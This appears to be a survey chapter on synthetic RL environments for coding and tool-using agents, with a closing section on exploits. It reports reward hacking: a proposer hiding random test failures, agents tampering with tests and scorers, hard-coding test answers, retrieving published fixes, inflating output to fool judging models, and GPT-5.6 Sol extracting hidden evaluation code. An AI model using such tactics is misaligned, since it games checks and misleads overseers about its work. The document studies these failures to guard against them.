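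### How a proposer could earn its reward without teaching anything

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues consider what a much more capable proposer might do. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver passes a task with the ideal probability, whether or not the solver learns anything.

If the proposer can change the tests, it can write one that passes at random about a quarter of the time. A rule against random tests might not stop this, because the test could instead calculate a number from the text of the solver's code and pass only for certain values. The same code would then always get the same result. The test could also recognise the original code and always pass it, which would satisfy the consistency checks.

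Restoring the original test files blocks the simplest version of this trick. But the proposer also writes the test script and the parser, and might be able to hide the random failure there. It could also put the failure in the program itself and scramble the codebase so thoroughly that the solver can't find it.

Even a proposer with valid tests could restrict itself to one kind of task and keep adjusting its difficulty. Wei and colleagues give the example of multiplying ever longer numbers. A proposer could also stay near its ideal solve rate by chaining more tasks together as the solver improves, even though the solver practises nothing new. If the solver succeeds at each task 60% of the time, it completes a chain of three about 22% of the time (0.6³). Once it has improved to 80%, it completes a chain of six at a similar rate, about 26% (0.8⁶).

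These strategies are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues don't report that their model used any of them. They still recommend limiting self-play, so that the proposer stays close to its original instructions, and basing tasks on large, varied collections of real code. They also advise against using self-play to improve a model's language without continued exposure to human writing, because two copies of a model could develop ways of communicating that people don't understand.

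This advice limits the comparison with AlphaZero, which mastered Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. More self-play can keep helping in those games because the whole aim is to find the best strategy, whereas a proposer in Self-play SWE-RL would stop being useful if it found its best strategy.

### What people still supply

People wrote the repositories, the tests that define each bug, and the history that the proposer can partly undo. The researchers wrote the instructions that keep the bugs from becoming trivial and set the minimum numbers of files and tests. The model creates the bug, chooses which tests count, and writes the script and parser for running them.

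Self-play SWE-RL therefore shows that a model can turn well-tested software into training tasks without human issue reports. Like SWE-smith, it provides little evidence about how well models write tests, and the proposer would have little to build tasks from in a project with few tests.

### SWE-growth and the tasks a solver cannot yet learn from

GRPO learns nothing from a valid bug if the solver's attempts to fix it all fail or all succeed. In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens in repository self-play. Out of 63 groups of four attempts, the solver failed every time in 47 and succeeded every time in three, so 79% of the groups gave no learning signal. The expected share would have been about 31% if the proposer had hit its ideal solve rate of 26%. The useful groups also came mostly from a few of the original issues, so the training signal was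 less varied than the list of tasks would suggest.

Their method adds a stronger teacher model that doesn't change during training. If the student fails a task in all four attempts but the teacher solves it at least twice, the student is fine-tuned on the teacher's repairs. The student then tries again, and the tasks it solves in only some attempts are used for reinforcement learning if the teacher still does better on them. The proposer earns a reward when its bug is used in either stage.

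SWE-growth needs more human material per task than Self-play SWE-RL. It starts from 101 real issues that programmers had already resolved, with tests and reference fixes. The model then plants new bugs in the repaired code. After an initial round and two further rounds, the scores were:

| Training | SWE-bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% (± 1.3) | 11.0% (± 1.7) |
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's repairs of about 6,800 existing tasks | 30.8% (± 0.9) | 9.8% (± 2.2) |
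| Self-play SWE-RL, reimplemented | 29.1% (± 1.3) | 13.1% (± 2.1) |
| The same, with the teacher added | 29.9% (± 1.4) | 14.7% (± 1.9) |
| SWE-growth | 31.7% (± 1.1) | 17.2% (± 2.2) |

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line work, which none of these methods trained on directly. SWE-growth did best on both benchmarks, but it beat ordinary fine-tuning on SWE-bench Pro by less than one point. All three self-play methods also began with a short round of fine-tuning on repairs by another strong model, Kimi K3. Without this initial round, SWE-growth scored 30.5%, slightly below ordinary fine-tuning.

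The margins are standard deviations over three tests of the same trained model, not over repeated training. The updates were also very small, with 14 training steps in the first full round, at a learning rate one sixtieth of the one in Self-play SWE-RL. Such small updates are unlikely to have a large effect, so gains of one or two points need confirmation from repeated training.

In Liang and colleagues' experiment, self-play without a teacher gained only 1.4 points on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 7.8 in the original work by Wei and colleagues. The experiment was not a close replication, because it used a different model and only a few hundred attempts at planting bugs, whereas Wei and colleagues ran each experiment on 512 processors.

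In this system too, it was unclear whether training the proposer helped. The share of bugs that the student solved every time rose from 8.7% to 24.0%, so more of them were too easy to be useful. The trained proposer produced nine tasks with mixed results, and the untrained proposer produced ten. The teacher outperformed the student on all nine of the trained proposer's tasks and on six of the untrained proposer's ten. This difference suits SWE-growth's selection rule, but the sample is small.

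Further rounds soon stopped helping. With 101 starting issues, the score on SWE-bench Pro levelled off at 32.0%. The peak was 32.6% with 400 issues and 33.3% with 1,000, so more human issues seem to help a little, though differences this small could be chance. On Terminal-Bench, the model that started from 1,000 issues scored 16.1%, lower than the one that started from 101.

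## Agent World Model and other environments written whole by models

Self-play SWE-RL did without human issue reports, but it still started from software and tests that people had written. Other pipelines have a model write the software as well. Agents can then practise work that leaves few public records, such as rebooking a patient or refunding an order. But the new software may not work, so an agent may do everything right and still fail. This is less of a risk when a program plants a bug in an established library, because the library's tests have already shown that the rest of the code runs.

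In many of these environments, the agent operates an application rather than editing code. It does this through *tools*, which are functions the application offers for actions such as looking up a patient or moving an appointment.

### From 100 website names to 1,000 applications

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Infinity Synthetic Environments for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe Agent World Model, a pipeline with which GPT-5 wrote 1,000 applications and 10,000 tasks. People supplied only the instructions and the names of 100 popular websites. The tasks come before the software, so that the model can fit the software to them:

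1. *Scenarios.* Starting from the 100 names, GPT-5 proposes further applications, for example a booking system for a clinic. Filters remove near-duplicates and limit common categories such as online shops. They keep only applications built around records that users create, look up, change or delete. News sites don't qualify, because a model can't meaningfully fake the articles.
2. *Tasks.* The model writes ten tasks for each application. One might be to move a named patient's appointment from Monday to Thursday at ten.
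3. *Database.* The model designs the tables that the ten tasks require and fills them with invented records. For the example task, the patient must exist and have an appointment on Monday.
4. *Tools.* The model lists the operations that the tasks require, then writes the code for them. In early trials without such a list, the tools were often inconsistent. The average application has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code.
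5. *Checker.* For each task, the model writes a program that compares the database before and after an attempt. Here it would look for the new appointment time.

The pipeline runs the code for the database and the tools as soon as the model has written it. If the code fails, the model receives the error message and tries again, up to five times. The pipeline can still accept a database if a few of its tables or records fail, and it only requires the finished application to start up and list its tools. Neither check shows that an agent can complete any of the tasks.

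The costs the paper lists for each stage add up to about $57 per 100 samples. The whole collection therefore probably cost less than $1,000 to generate, which is within the usual price range for a single commissioned task.

### Bugs, blocked tasks and difficulty

Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 inspect 100 of the applications. GPT-5.1 found bugs in 74% of them and Claude in 83%. Many of these bugs are minor. The researchers examined them by hand and attributed 44% to unusual inputs that the code fails to handle, which an agent might never enter. More seriously, GPT-5.1 judged 14.0% of the tasks to be blocked, and Claude 11.5%. For EnvScaler, a similar collection of 191 environments, the shares were 57.1% and 46.8%. The researchers don't report checking these shares by hand.

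The tasks are fairly hard even for strong models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 62.6% of them and GPT-5.1 completed 36.1%, though Wang and colleagues note that GPT-5.1 sometimes ignored the instructions on how to use the tools. On the longest tasks, which need at least 11 tool calls, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 31.0% and GPT-5.1 completed 3.0%.

Some of this difficulty may come from the step limit. Claude had 20 steps per task and ran out on 13.7% of all tasks. Its failures on the longest tasks make up about 12% of all tasks, so many of those failures could have happened because it needed more steps.

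The paper also cites the tasks that smaller models never solved during training as evidence of real difficulty. These were 24% to 28% of the tasks for Wang and colleagues' three Qwen models. But no model can solve a blocked task, and if blocked tasks were as common in the training set as in the inspected sample, they would make up roughly half of the unsolved ones. The audit of SWE-Gym found the same problem in human-built tasks, since most of the tasks that a model never solved had unfair tests.

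### A judging model, checking code, or both

The checking program's result is not enough to set the reward, because the application itself may be faulty. In one example, an agent had to create a routine in an application that did not respond as it should. The database looked the same before and after, so a program that expected a new record would report failure, but the trajectory showed that the agent had taken valid steps toward the goal.

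A judging model that reads only the trajectory can make the opposite mistake. In another example, a misleading error message led the agent to duplicate an event and add a session to the duplicate. Every later tool call succeeded, so the attempt looked fine, but the original event in the database was unchanged.

Agent World Model therefore gives GPT-5 both the trajectory and the checking program's findings, and GPT-5 returns one of four verdicts. A completed task earns 1 and a partly completed one 0.1, while an agent error and an environment error both earn 0. An agent that runs into a broken application gets the same reward as one that makes a mistake. If the fault stops every attempt in a group, GRPO gets no training signal from that group, but a fault that appears only sometimes still penalises the attempts it affects.

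To compare the verifiers, the researchers trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with the judging model alone, the checking code alone, or both. They tested them on BFCLv3, which measures whether a model calls functions correctly, on τ²-bench, which simulates customer service, and on MCP-Universe, which uses real online services. The scores below are in that order, in percent:

| Verifier used in training | 4 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters | 14 billion parameters |
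|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 54.9 / 15.8 / 6.1 | 53.8 / 26.4 / 6.7 | 61.3 / 36.7 / 8.4 |
| Judging model alone | 51.9 / 15.7 / 6.7 | 55.5 / 26.4 / 10.6 | 65.4 / 31.0 / 10.6 |
| Checking code alone | 55.7 / 14.9 / 6.1 | 60.0 / 29.6 / 5.6 | 65.0 / 29.5 / 8.4 |
| Both | 64.5 / 22.6 / 6.7 | 65.9 / 33.5 / 11.2 | 70.2 / 39.0 / 12.3 |

The combination scored highest in eight of the nine comparisons and tied for highest in the ninth. R2E-Gym reports a similar result for ranking patches, where tests and a judging model also worked better together than separately.

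It is less clear whether the judging model or the checking code is better alone. Wang and colleagues describe the judging model as the weakest verifier, but it beat the checking code in six of the nine comparisons. On MCP-Universe, the scores are multiples of 1/179, so the 8-billion-parameter model apparently solved 19 tasks after training with the judge, 10 with the code and 20 with both. The code-only reward gave no partial credit, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

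Training with a poor verifier can be worse than not training at all. The largest model's score on τ²-bench fell by six to seven points when it trained with either verifier alone, but rose by about two points with both. The researchers appear to have trained each model once, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

The paper also tests whether the judge gives the same verdict each time. Three models each judged 100 trajectories five times. GPT-5.1 gave the same verdict all five times for 90.8% of the trajectories, compared with 82.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 76.3% for an open Qwen model. These figures and the agreement between pairs of verdicts imply that about 3% of GPT-5.1's verdicts differed from its majority verdict on the same trajectory. Random errors at that rate would do little harm. But a judge that makes the same mistake five times also counts as consistent, and the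 paper doesn't compare the verdicts with human ones.

### What produced the improvement

Besides the environments and the verifier, the best training runs combined several things, including a limit on how much of its earlier work the model could see. Agents often run with a shortened history to save space, so Wang and colleagues applied the same limit during training. When trained without this limit, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 55.4, 15.9 and 6.1 on the three benchmarks, almost exactly as before training. The same applications and verifier were therefore of little use to that model without the limit.

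Most of the improvement on BFCLv3 was also in simple tasks. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 26.7 points on tasks with few tool calls and only 1.1 on those with many. Training penalised every badly formed call, so the model may have learned mainly to format calls correctly rather than to plan longer tasks.

A comparison with simulated software gives better evidence that the applications themselves help. GPT-5 simulated the applications by making up the response to each tool call, while the tasks and tools stayed the same. Models trained with the real code scored higher in all nine comparisons. On BFCLv3, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 65.9% when trained with the code and 52.5% when trained with the simulation. Code keeps track of earlier changes, which a simulating model may forget or contradict.

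None of the models trained on human-built environments, so the study can't show whether synthesized ones are better or worse. The human-built collections that Wang and colleagues list may be too small for such a comparison, with between two and eleven environments each. Training on only 10 synthesized applications made the smallest model much worse, while 100 improved it and 526 improved it further.

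### Websites where half the tasks were impossible

Agent World Model relies on a judging model to account for faulty software. In *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) instead repaired the software before training. They had a language model generate 500 websites, including shops, banks and government services, with 6,842 tasks. A program then searched for a sequence of actions that would complete each task, and found one for only 48.6% of them.

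The sites often looked convincing. One site's task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30. The mouse was priced at $24.99 in the product list but $34.99 on its own page. No agent could have completed the purchase, because the "add to cart" button changed the page without adding anything to the cart's records, the route to the cart was missing, and no button could mark an order as placed.

The repair process begins with simple rules that find broken links, invalid records and similar faults. Four copies of GPT-4 with different instructions then check page structure, content, consistency between pages, and whether tasks can be completed. When one finds a fault, others recheck whatever the fault might affect. The pipeline first repairs faults that are severe or cause other faults. For the mouse, it copied the database's price to every page, added the missing route, and connected the buttons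 to the records. The process is meant to continue until no serious faults remain and every task has a working sequence of actions.

The results before and after different kinds of repair were:

| Repair method | Tasks with a working sequence | Human success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48.6% | 36.9% |
| Simple rules only | 53.2% | 27.2% |
| One model | 70.4% | 54.3% |
| Majority vote of five model reviews | 79.6% | 69.1% |
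| AutoGen, a general multi-agent system | 88.7% | 89.2% |
| Full method | 94.8% | 91.4% |

The human results support the main finding, but two are odd. People's success fell by almost ten points after repair by simple rules, even though more tasks had become possible. With AutoGen, people completed slightly more tasks than the search found to be possible. Zhang and colleagues do not describe the testers or say how many tasks they tried, so it is hard to tell whether these differences arose by chance or because the search misses some solutions.

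A more basic concern is that the same kind of search both guided the repairs and measured their success. To address this, Zhang and colleagues wrote a second search program and replayed 240 tasks themselves. In their replay, 91.7% of the repaired tasks worked, compared with 44.8% of the raw ones. The improvement is therefore probably real, although a replay by people outside the project would be stronger evidence.

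A working sequence of actions, like a reference fix in a repository task, shows only that an agent can satisfy the condition for success. If the task were to buy a mouse under $30 and the condition only required some order to exist, an agent could pass by buying a keyboard.

### What the repairs did for training

Zhang and colleagues trained a very small network on the websites, with fewer than 10 million parameters. It chooses among the links, buttons and text fields on the current page. They then tested it on three existing benchmarks without any further training:

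| Training | WebArena | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw websites | 12.4% (± 2.4) | 29.6% (± 2.5) | 38.9% (± 2.8) |
| Repaired websites, reward at the end only | 14.7% (± 2.5) | 37.2% (± 2.8) | 48.5% (± 3.1) |
| Repaired websites, reward for progress | 18.6% (± 2.8) | 43.8% (± 3.0) | 55.4% (± 3.1) |

The last row combines the effects of repairing the sites and rewarding intermediate steps, such as putting the right product in the cart. If the network trained on raw sites also received a reward only at the end, the repairs account for somewhat less than half of the improvement on WebArena and somewhat more than half on the other two benchmarks. The repairs' effect on WebArena, 2.3 points, is within the margins of error.

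These results come from a network hundreds of times smaller than the smallest Qwen model above. It has to learn almost everything from its rewards, so misleading rewards may harm it more than they would a language model that already knows how online shopping works.

The study also shows that counting faults is a poor way to judge an environment. Strange or invalid content was the most common fault in raw sites, but it often did little harm when the researchers put individual faults back into repaired sites. Missing submit buttons and impossible success conditions were rarer but lowered the network's success most in that test.

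In another test, Zhang and colleagues compared ways of scoring unfinished attempts. A judging model that saw only the pages gave high scores to some attempts because the screen looked right, even though the database was wrong. Scores based on the database matched final success better. Wang and colleagues found code-based checks unreliable partly because their applications were faulty, so such checks may become more useful once the software works.

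### Writing projects and tests from nothing

*Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* applies the same idea to programming. In its pipeline, SWE-Playground, models invent a software project, divide it into tasks about the size of a pull request, and list what the tests for each task should cover. One agent sets up the files without working functions, and another writes the tests. An agent then writes the code that has to pass them.

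Because of this order, no reference fix exists when the agent writes the tests. The researchers tell the agent to make the tests as strict as possible, then let the solver read them because the solver would otherwise have little chance of matching every detail. As in Self-play SWE-RL, the pipeline restores the original tests before scoring.

The paper argues that tests and code check each other, since a mistake in either should make the tests fail. That holds only if the solver doesn't adapt its code to a faulty test. For example, if a test for the calendar library expected 365 days from 1 March 2023 to 1 March 2024 instead of 366, a solver could read the test and write code that returns 365, and the test would pass. The risk is greater because Claude Sonnet 4 wrote both the tests and the code. The paper doesn't report how often faulty tests and code agreed.

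They collected 704 trajectories from 28 projects. In 280 of them, the agent builds parts of a project. In 213, it repairs a planted bug, and in 183, it writes a test that reveals one. In the remaining 28, it rewrites a whole library after the pipeline has emptied every function. These 28 had no verifier, because an agent could rarely pass all of the strict tests in one attempt.

The researchers fine-tuned two Qwen models on the full set. The table gives their scores in percent, first for the 7-billion-parameter model and then for the 32-billion-parameter model. In SWT-Bench, agents write tests that reproduce reported bugs, and in Commit-0, they build libraries from scratch.

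| Training data | Trajectories | SWE-bench Verified | SWT-Bench | Commit-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1.8 / 7.0 | 0.7 / 9.4 | 5.2 / 6.6 |
| SWE-Gym | 491 | 10.6 / 20.6 | 1.4 / 3.3 | 7.2 / 7.2 |
| R2E-Gym | 3,321 | 19.0 / 34.4 | 0.7 / 3.3 | 7.3 / 9.5 |
| SWE-smith | About 2,000 / 5,016 | 15.2 / 40.2 | 0.0 / 13.8 | 7.5 / 7.5 |
| SWE-Playground | 704 | 17.0 / 31.2 | 4.5 / 18.1 | 8.5 / 10.4 |

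On SWE-bench Verified, the larger SWE-Playground model did worse than those trained on R2E-Gym and SWE-smith. The smaller one scored between the other two, but within two points of each, which is too close to rank the three. SWE-Playground used about 21% as many trajectories as R2E-Gym, but each was nearly three times as long, so it had about 60% as much training data measured in tokens.

The teacher model may also explain some of SWE-Playground's efficiency. Claude Sonnet 4 produced its trajectories, whereas R2E-Gym used Claude 3.5 Sonnet and SWE-smith mainly used Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The results show that a model can learn to repair real software from projects with no human code, but not that it learns more per example from them than from human-written projects.

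### Whether variety of task types helps

SWE-Playground's clearest lead is on SWT-Bench and Commit-0. Judging by the percentages, the larger model solved 50 SWT-Bench tasks, compared with 38 for SWE-smith's model. Training on SWE-Gym or R2E-Gym made the larger model worse at reproducing bugs.

However, the researchers designed the extra task types to match these benchmarks, and the other training sets contain only repair tasks. SWE-Playground's model was therefore trained for all three benchmarks and its competitors for only one. Its lead shows that training a model to write tests helps it write tests, but gives little evidence about how it would perform on unfamiliar work.

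BigCodeBench consists of self-contained programming problems that none of the training sets imitate, so it is closer to a test of unfamiliar work. The smaller SWE-Playground model scored 14.2% on it, below the untrained model (17.6%) and R2E-Gym's model (16.9%), but above SWE-Gym's (12.2%) and SWE-smith's (6.1%). All four kinds of agent training lowered the score, so a varied training mixture didn't prevent the loss.

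The best evidence for variety comes from training the smaller model on parts of the data:

| Task types | Trajectories | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Building projects | 280 | 8.6% |
| Repairing bugs | 213 | 11.0% |
| Both | 493 | 11.0% |
| Both, plus reproducing bugs and rewriting libraries | 704 | 17.0% |

Adding the last two types raised the score by six points, or 30 benchmark tasks, although neither type consists of repairs. More data alone probably doesn't explain the gain, since adding 280 project-building trajectories to the repair set had made no difference. The full set also cut the share of attempts that ended without a patch from 12.6% to 6.4%, but at these success rates the extra patches would add only about one point.

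Practice at reproducing bugs could plausibly help agents with repairs, since they can use the same skill to check their fixes, as in SWE-smith's experiments. But the researchers appear to have trained each version once, and they didn't compare mixtures of equal size. The result also doesn't depend on writing projects from scratch, since a pipeline could hide the tests for a planted bug in an existing library and have the agent write new ones.

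### Tasks that come with their own solution

Developers of large models also use environments that models have written. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) reports 1,827 such environments for general agent work, intended to be hard to solve but easy to verify. For example, finding a timetable that satisfies many conditions can take a long search, but checking a finished one is quick. An agent first builds the environment and its tools. It then starts with a simple task based on the database and writes a solution and a checking function for it in Python.

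When a model writes a solution along with a task, running the solution is a useful check before accepting the task. In *Envs-FORGE* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model rewrites a command-line task together with its files, solution, tests and container. The pipeline checks the format, file paths, length and overlap with other tasks, then builds the container and runs the solution. It accepts the task only if the solution earns the full reward. Each of the four methods compared in the paper generated 194 to 210 task folders to get 100 accepted tasks, so a large share of what models write may fail even this basic check.

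The rule is weaker than the one for SWE-bench tasks, whose tests must also fail before the fix. As Wu and colleagues describe their rule, a test that always passes would satisfy it. Running the tests once without the solution would be an easy way to find such tests.

For coding, DeepSeek stayed closer to human work. The tens of thousands of coding environments in *DeepSeek-V3.2* came from real GitHub issues and pull requests, in languages including Python, Java and C++, and an agent only had to install the software. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes a similar approach to general agent tasks, in which a pipeline uses a model to build environments around employees' real workflows, drawing on complaints and failed attempts that they submitted. Coding tasks come partly from employees' and outside partners' sessions with coding agents, and the developers keep those that are highly complex or that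 the model handled badly.

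## Exploits found in synthesized and human-built tasks

Many of the faulty tests described so far reward honest but incomplete repairs. In an exploit, the agent instead gets around the task. Studies of exploits measure two different things: how many tasks a model can exploit when asked to, and how often agents exploit tasks during ordinary attempts.

### Answers left in the environment

Every task taken from public code has a known answer, because the project's maintainers have already fixed the bug. SWE-bench's containers used to include the repository's later history, so an agent could find the fix there. The benchmark's maintainers have since removed that history, but older copies of the containers still have it. The fix is usually on the public web as well.

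Cursor, a company that makes a code editor and its own coding models, measured how often agents use these sources. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that an auditing model read 731 attempts at SWE-bench Pro by Claude Opus 4.8 without being told which had passed. In 57% of the attempts, the agent found the merged fix or the corrected file on the web, and in 9% it found the fix in the repository's history. In 63% of the successful attempts, the agent had retrieved the fix instead of working it out.

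Cursor then deleted the history before each attempt and blocked internet access except to approved package registries. Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and Cursor's Composer 2.5 fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes, which is about 55% of all the tasks, but its score fell by only 14 points with the block in place. Some of that drop may have occurred because the block also kept agents from reading documentation online. Apparently the model could have solved most of those tasks without looking up the answer, so the number of exploits is a poor measure of how much they inflate a score. Even an unnecessary lookup does harm in training, because the reward reinforces searching for a published fix.

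Synthesized tasks can also leak their solutions. When a pipeline plants a bug, the repository's history still contains the working code, so *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* withholds that history from its solver.

Deleting a project's version history may not remove every trace of the solution. Some of Composer 2.5's training tasks came from *feature deletion*, in which an agent removes a feature from a working project and the model has to write it again. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* gives two examples of exploits the model found in these synthesized tasks. In one, the model recovered the name and inputs of a deleted function from a cache left by a type checker, a tool that looks for mismatched kinds of data. In the other, it decompiled Java bytecode, the compiled form of a program, to reconstruct the interface of an outside library.

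The second example is debatable as an exploit, because engineers sometimes decompile a library they have to work with. Cursor found both cases with monitoring tools but doesn't report how common they were or how it repaired the tasks. One plausible repair is to delete all generated files after removing the feature and rebuild only what the remaining code needs.

### Specifications that any program satisfies

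In formal verification, software proves that a program meets its specification for every input. The specification consists of *preconditions*, which must hold when the program starts, and *postconditions*, which must hold when it finishes. For a function that adds the numbers from 1 to *n*, the postcondition could be that the result equals *n*(*n* + 1)/2. If the postcondition were only that the result equals itself, every program would satisfy it, and the proof would not show that the function adds correctly.

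Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *EXVERUS*, found trivially true conditions like this in many proof tasks that another project had machine-translated from one verification language to another, and they describe this as a sign of reward hacking. The translator, not the solver, introduced these conditions. A pipeline that accepts any translation it can prove favours conditions that are easy to prove.

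A model was asked five times whether each task was trivial, and the majority answer decided whether the task was kept. This left 67 tasks, but the paper doesn't report how many were rejected or whether a person checked the model's answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 proved 95.5% of the remaining tasks, compared with at most 28.6% of 28 tasks that experts had translated by hand from the programming practice site LeetCode. The 67 tasks may have come from easier problems, but some empty conditions could also have passed the filter.

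Human-built tasks can have a similar flaw. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined a sample from Open-SWE-Traces, NVIDIA's collection of agents' attempts at tasks from real pull requests. In two tasks, the tests covered only unrelated work that programmers had included in the same pull request, so a patch that ignored the reported issue earned the full reward.

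The usual check with the reference fix would not reveal this. A trivially true postcondition is easier to detect. If the proof still succeeds for a deliberately wrong program, the specification is too weak.

### Tests that the agent can change or read

An agent that can edit the tests can pass them without fixing the bug. In the calendar library, for example, it could change the expected number of days from 366 to 365. Self-play SWE-RL and SWE-Playground both prevent this by restoring the original tests before scoring. Neither reports how often a solver tried to change the tests, so there is no documented rate for synthesized tasks.

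For tasks made from real GitHub pull requests, the Qwen Team gives rates in *The Verification Horizon* (2026). An automated review looked for suspicious behaviour in attempts by one of its models, which passed 60.0% of the time overall:

| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Pass rate of those attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tampering with the tests | 3.7% | 47.3% |
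| Tampering with the scoring program | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Fitting the patch to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Looking up an outside fix | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving the solution itself | 4.3% | 72.3% |

The developers had already removed later project history and cut off network access for tasks that didn't need it. Attempts that involved tampering passed less often than average, which the Qwen Team takes as a sign that these precautions reduced the benefit of cheating. Another explanation is that agents tamper mostly when stuck on a hard task. Some of the apparent tampering may be innocent, since engineers often read a project's history to understand its code.

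Restoring the tests does not stop an agent from writing code that detects them. SWE-smith leaves its fail-to-pass tests where the agent can read them, and Rajan found exploits in the trajectories used to train SWE-smith's 32-billion-parameter model. One patch made an exception for the exact path that the test checks. Another detected the test's random numbers and looked up the answers in a stored table. Both patches had earned the reward, so the model learned to imitate them.

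Rajan found similar patches on human-built tasks by asking a model to cheat. One patch, for an astronomy library in SWE-bench Verified, behaved differently while particular test functions were running. Another was a table of the 16 queries in the tests, for a task in SWE-bench Pro V2, a repaired edition of SWE-bench Pro. These patches show what the tests allow, but unlike the SWE-smith patches, they did not come from ordinary attempts.

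### Judging models that reward the wrong thing

Exploits against a judging model depend more on the evidence the judge receives than on who wrote the task. *The Verification Horizon* describes judges that scored web pages from their source code and screenshots. Models trained with these judges learned to write increasingly long code because longer code scored higher. Another judge operated each page in a browser and scored the results. Training with that judge gave better test scores without the growth in code length.

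*Gaia2* (2026) describes an agent that learned to fill its answers with strings of increasingly complex code until the judging model accepted wrong ones. The researchers added a check on the style of the answers, and the exploit did not return in later experiments. The paper does not report how often the exploit worked.

The R2E-Gym researchers suspected, on indirect evidence, that an agent's confident remarks could mislead a judge. Rajan measured a related weakness by having a model write new tests to block known exploits and a judging model decide whether they would work. The judge reported that seven of eight tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one. Across four versions of the experiment, 31 of the 61 favourable verdicts that could be checked by running the tests were right. The judge was assessing tests, not an agent's account of its own work, so these studies don't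 measure how often confident accounts mislead a judge.

### The same attacker on SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym

Rajan also comes closest to a direct comparison, using Claude Sonnet 4 to attack tasks from both SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym. For each SWE-bench task, Rajan gave the model the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the start of the reference fix. The model then wrote up to three patches meant to pass the tests without solving the issue. Rajan ran each passing patch and the reference fix on a set of inputs and counted the task as exploitable if any patch's result differed from the fix's.

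By this measure, 11 of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks (22%) were exploitable, as were two to four of 16 R2E-Gym tasks (13% to 25%). The R2E-Gym figure is a range because Rajan kept only excerpts of those patches, and on two of the tasks the attacker may have written the correct fix. With only 16 tasks, the true R2E-Gym rate could be from about 4% to 50%, so it's unclear which collection is harder to exploit.

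It is also not a clean comparison of synthesized and human-built tasks, since people made R2E-Gym's bugs and fixes. A patch that behaves differently from the reference fix isn't necessarily wrong. The difference appeared on an input that the issue mentions in only four of the 49 SWE-bench tasks.

A second comparison uses patches that agents had submitted in ordinary attempts and that the tests had accepted. A model wrote scripts to compare each patch with the reference fix, and further model reviews decided whether the differences made the patch wrong:

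| Collection of attempts | Bugs in the tasks | Patches compared | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | Mostly planted | 873 | 60 (6.9%) |
| R2E-Gym | From real commits | 485 | 26 (5.4%) |
| Open-SWE-Traces | From real pull requests | 384 | 9 (2.3%) |

The difference between SWE-smith and R2E-Gym could easily be chance. A second model's review of the SWE-smith patches flagged more of them, and 10.5% were wrong according to at least one of the two reviews. No person labelled any of the cases.

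The lower rate for Open-SWE-Traces doesn't show that human-built tasks are safer. Different agents made the attempts, and Rajan used a stricter review that left some suspicious patches unexamined. If all the unexamined patches were wrong, the rate would be 4.4%. Seven of the nine wrong patches were incomplete or harmful repairs, not attempts to cheat.

These rates are much lower than the one Liu and colleagues report for R2E-Gym, where 28% of tasks have tests that accept a wrong patch. Both results can be true, because a task's tests can accept wrong patches that agents rarely submit.

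### Why exploit counts are hard to compare

The share of tasks found to be exploitable depends heavily on the attacker. On SWE-bench Verified, it rose from 22% to 58%, averaged over three runs, when Claude Sonnet 5.5 replaced Sonnet 4. The share fell to 32% when Rajan stopped showing Sonnet 5.5 part of the reference fix. In that setting, nearly a third of the passing patches were copies of the correct fix, possibly from memory, so counting every passing patch as an exploit would have overstated the rate.

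Instructions and task difficulty also affect how often models cheat. Jain reports that agents tried to cheat more often when told to keep working without stopping. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that models trained to solve programming problems cheated less on LeetCode problems than on the easier HumanEval benchmark, and suggests that harder problems are also harder to cheat on. A collection of difficult tasks may therefore seem resistant to exploits only because the model can't yet carry out the exploits.

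Detection tools can give very different results even on the same benchmark, as they did on the human-built DeepSWE. Rajan's procedure confirmed 12 of 1,344 passing patches as wrong, or 0.9%, while TestJack, an auditing tool that writes new tests for each passing attempt, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts. The tools examined different models and attempts, and they also used different standards. To count a patch as wrong, Rajan's procedure required a difference on a stated requirement and agreement among three model reviews, while TestJack requires a failed test that the reference solution passes.

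How evaluators treat detected cheating can change a result just as much. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The test suite has over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

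METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the evaluation or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. The estimated time horizon depended on how METR scored those attempts:

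| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

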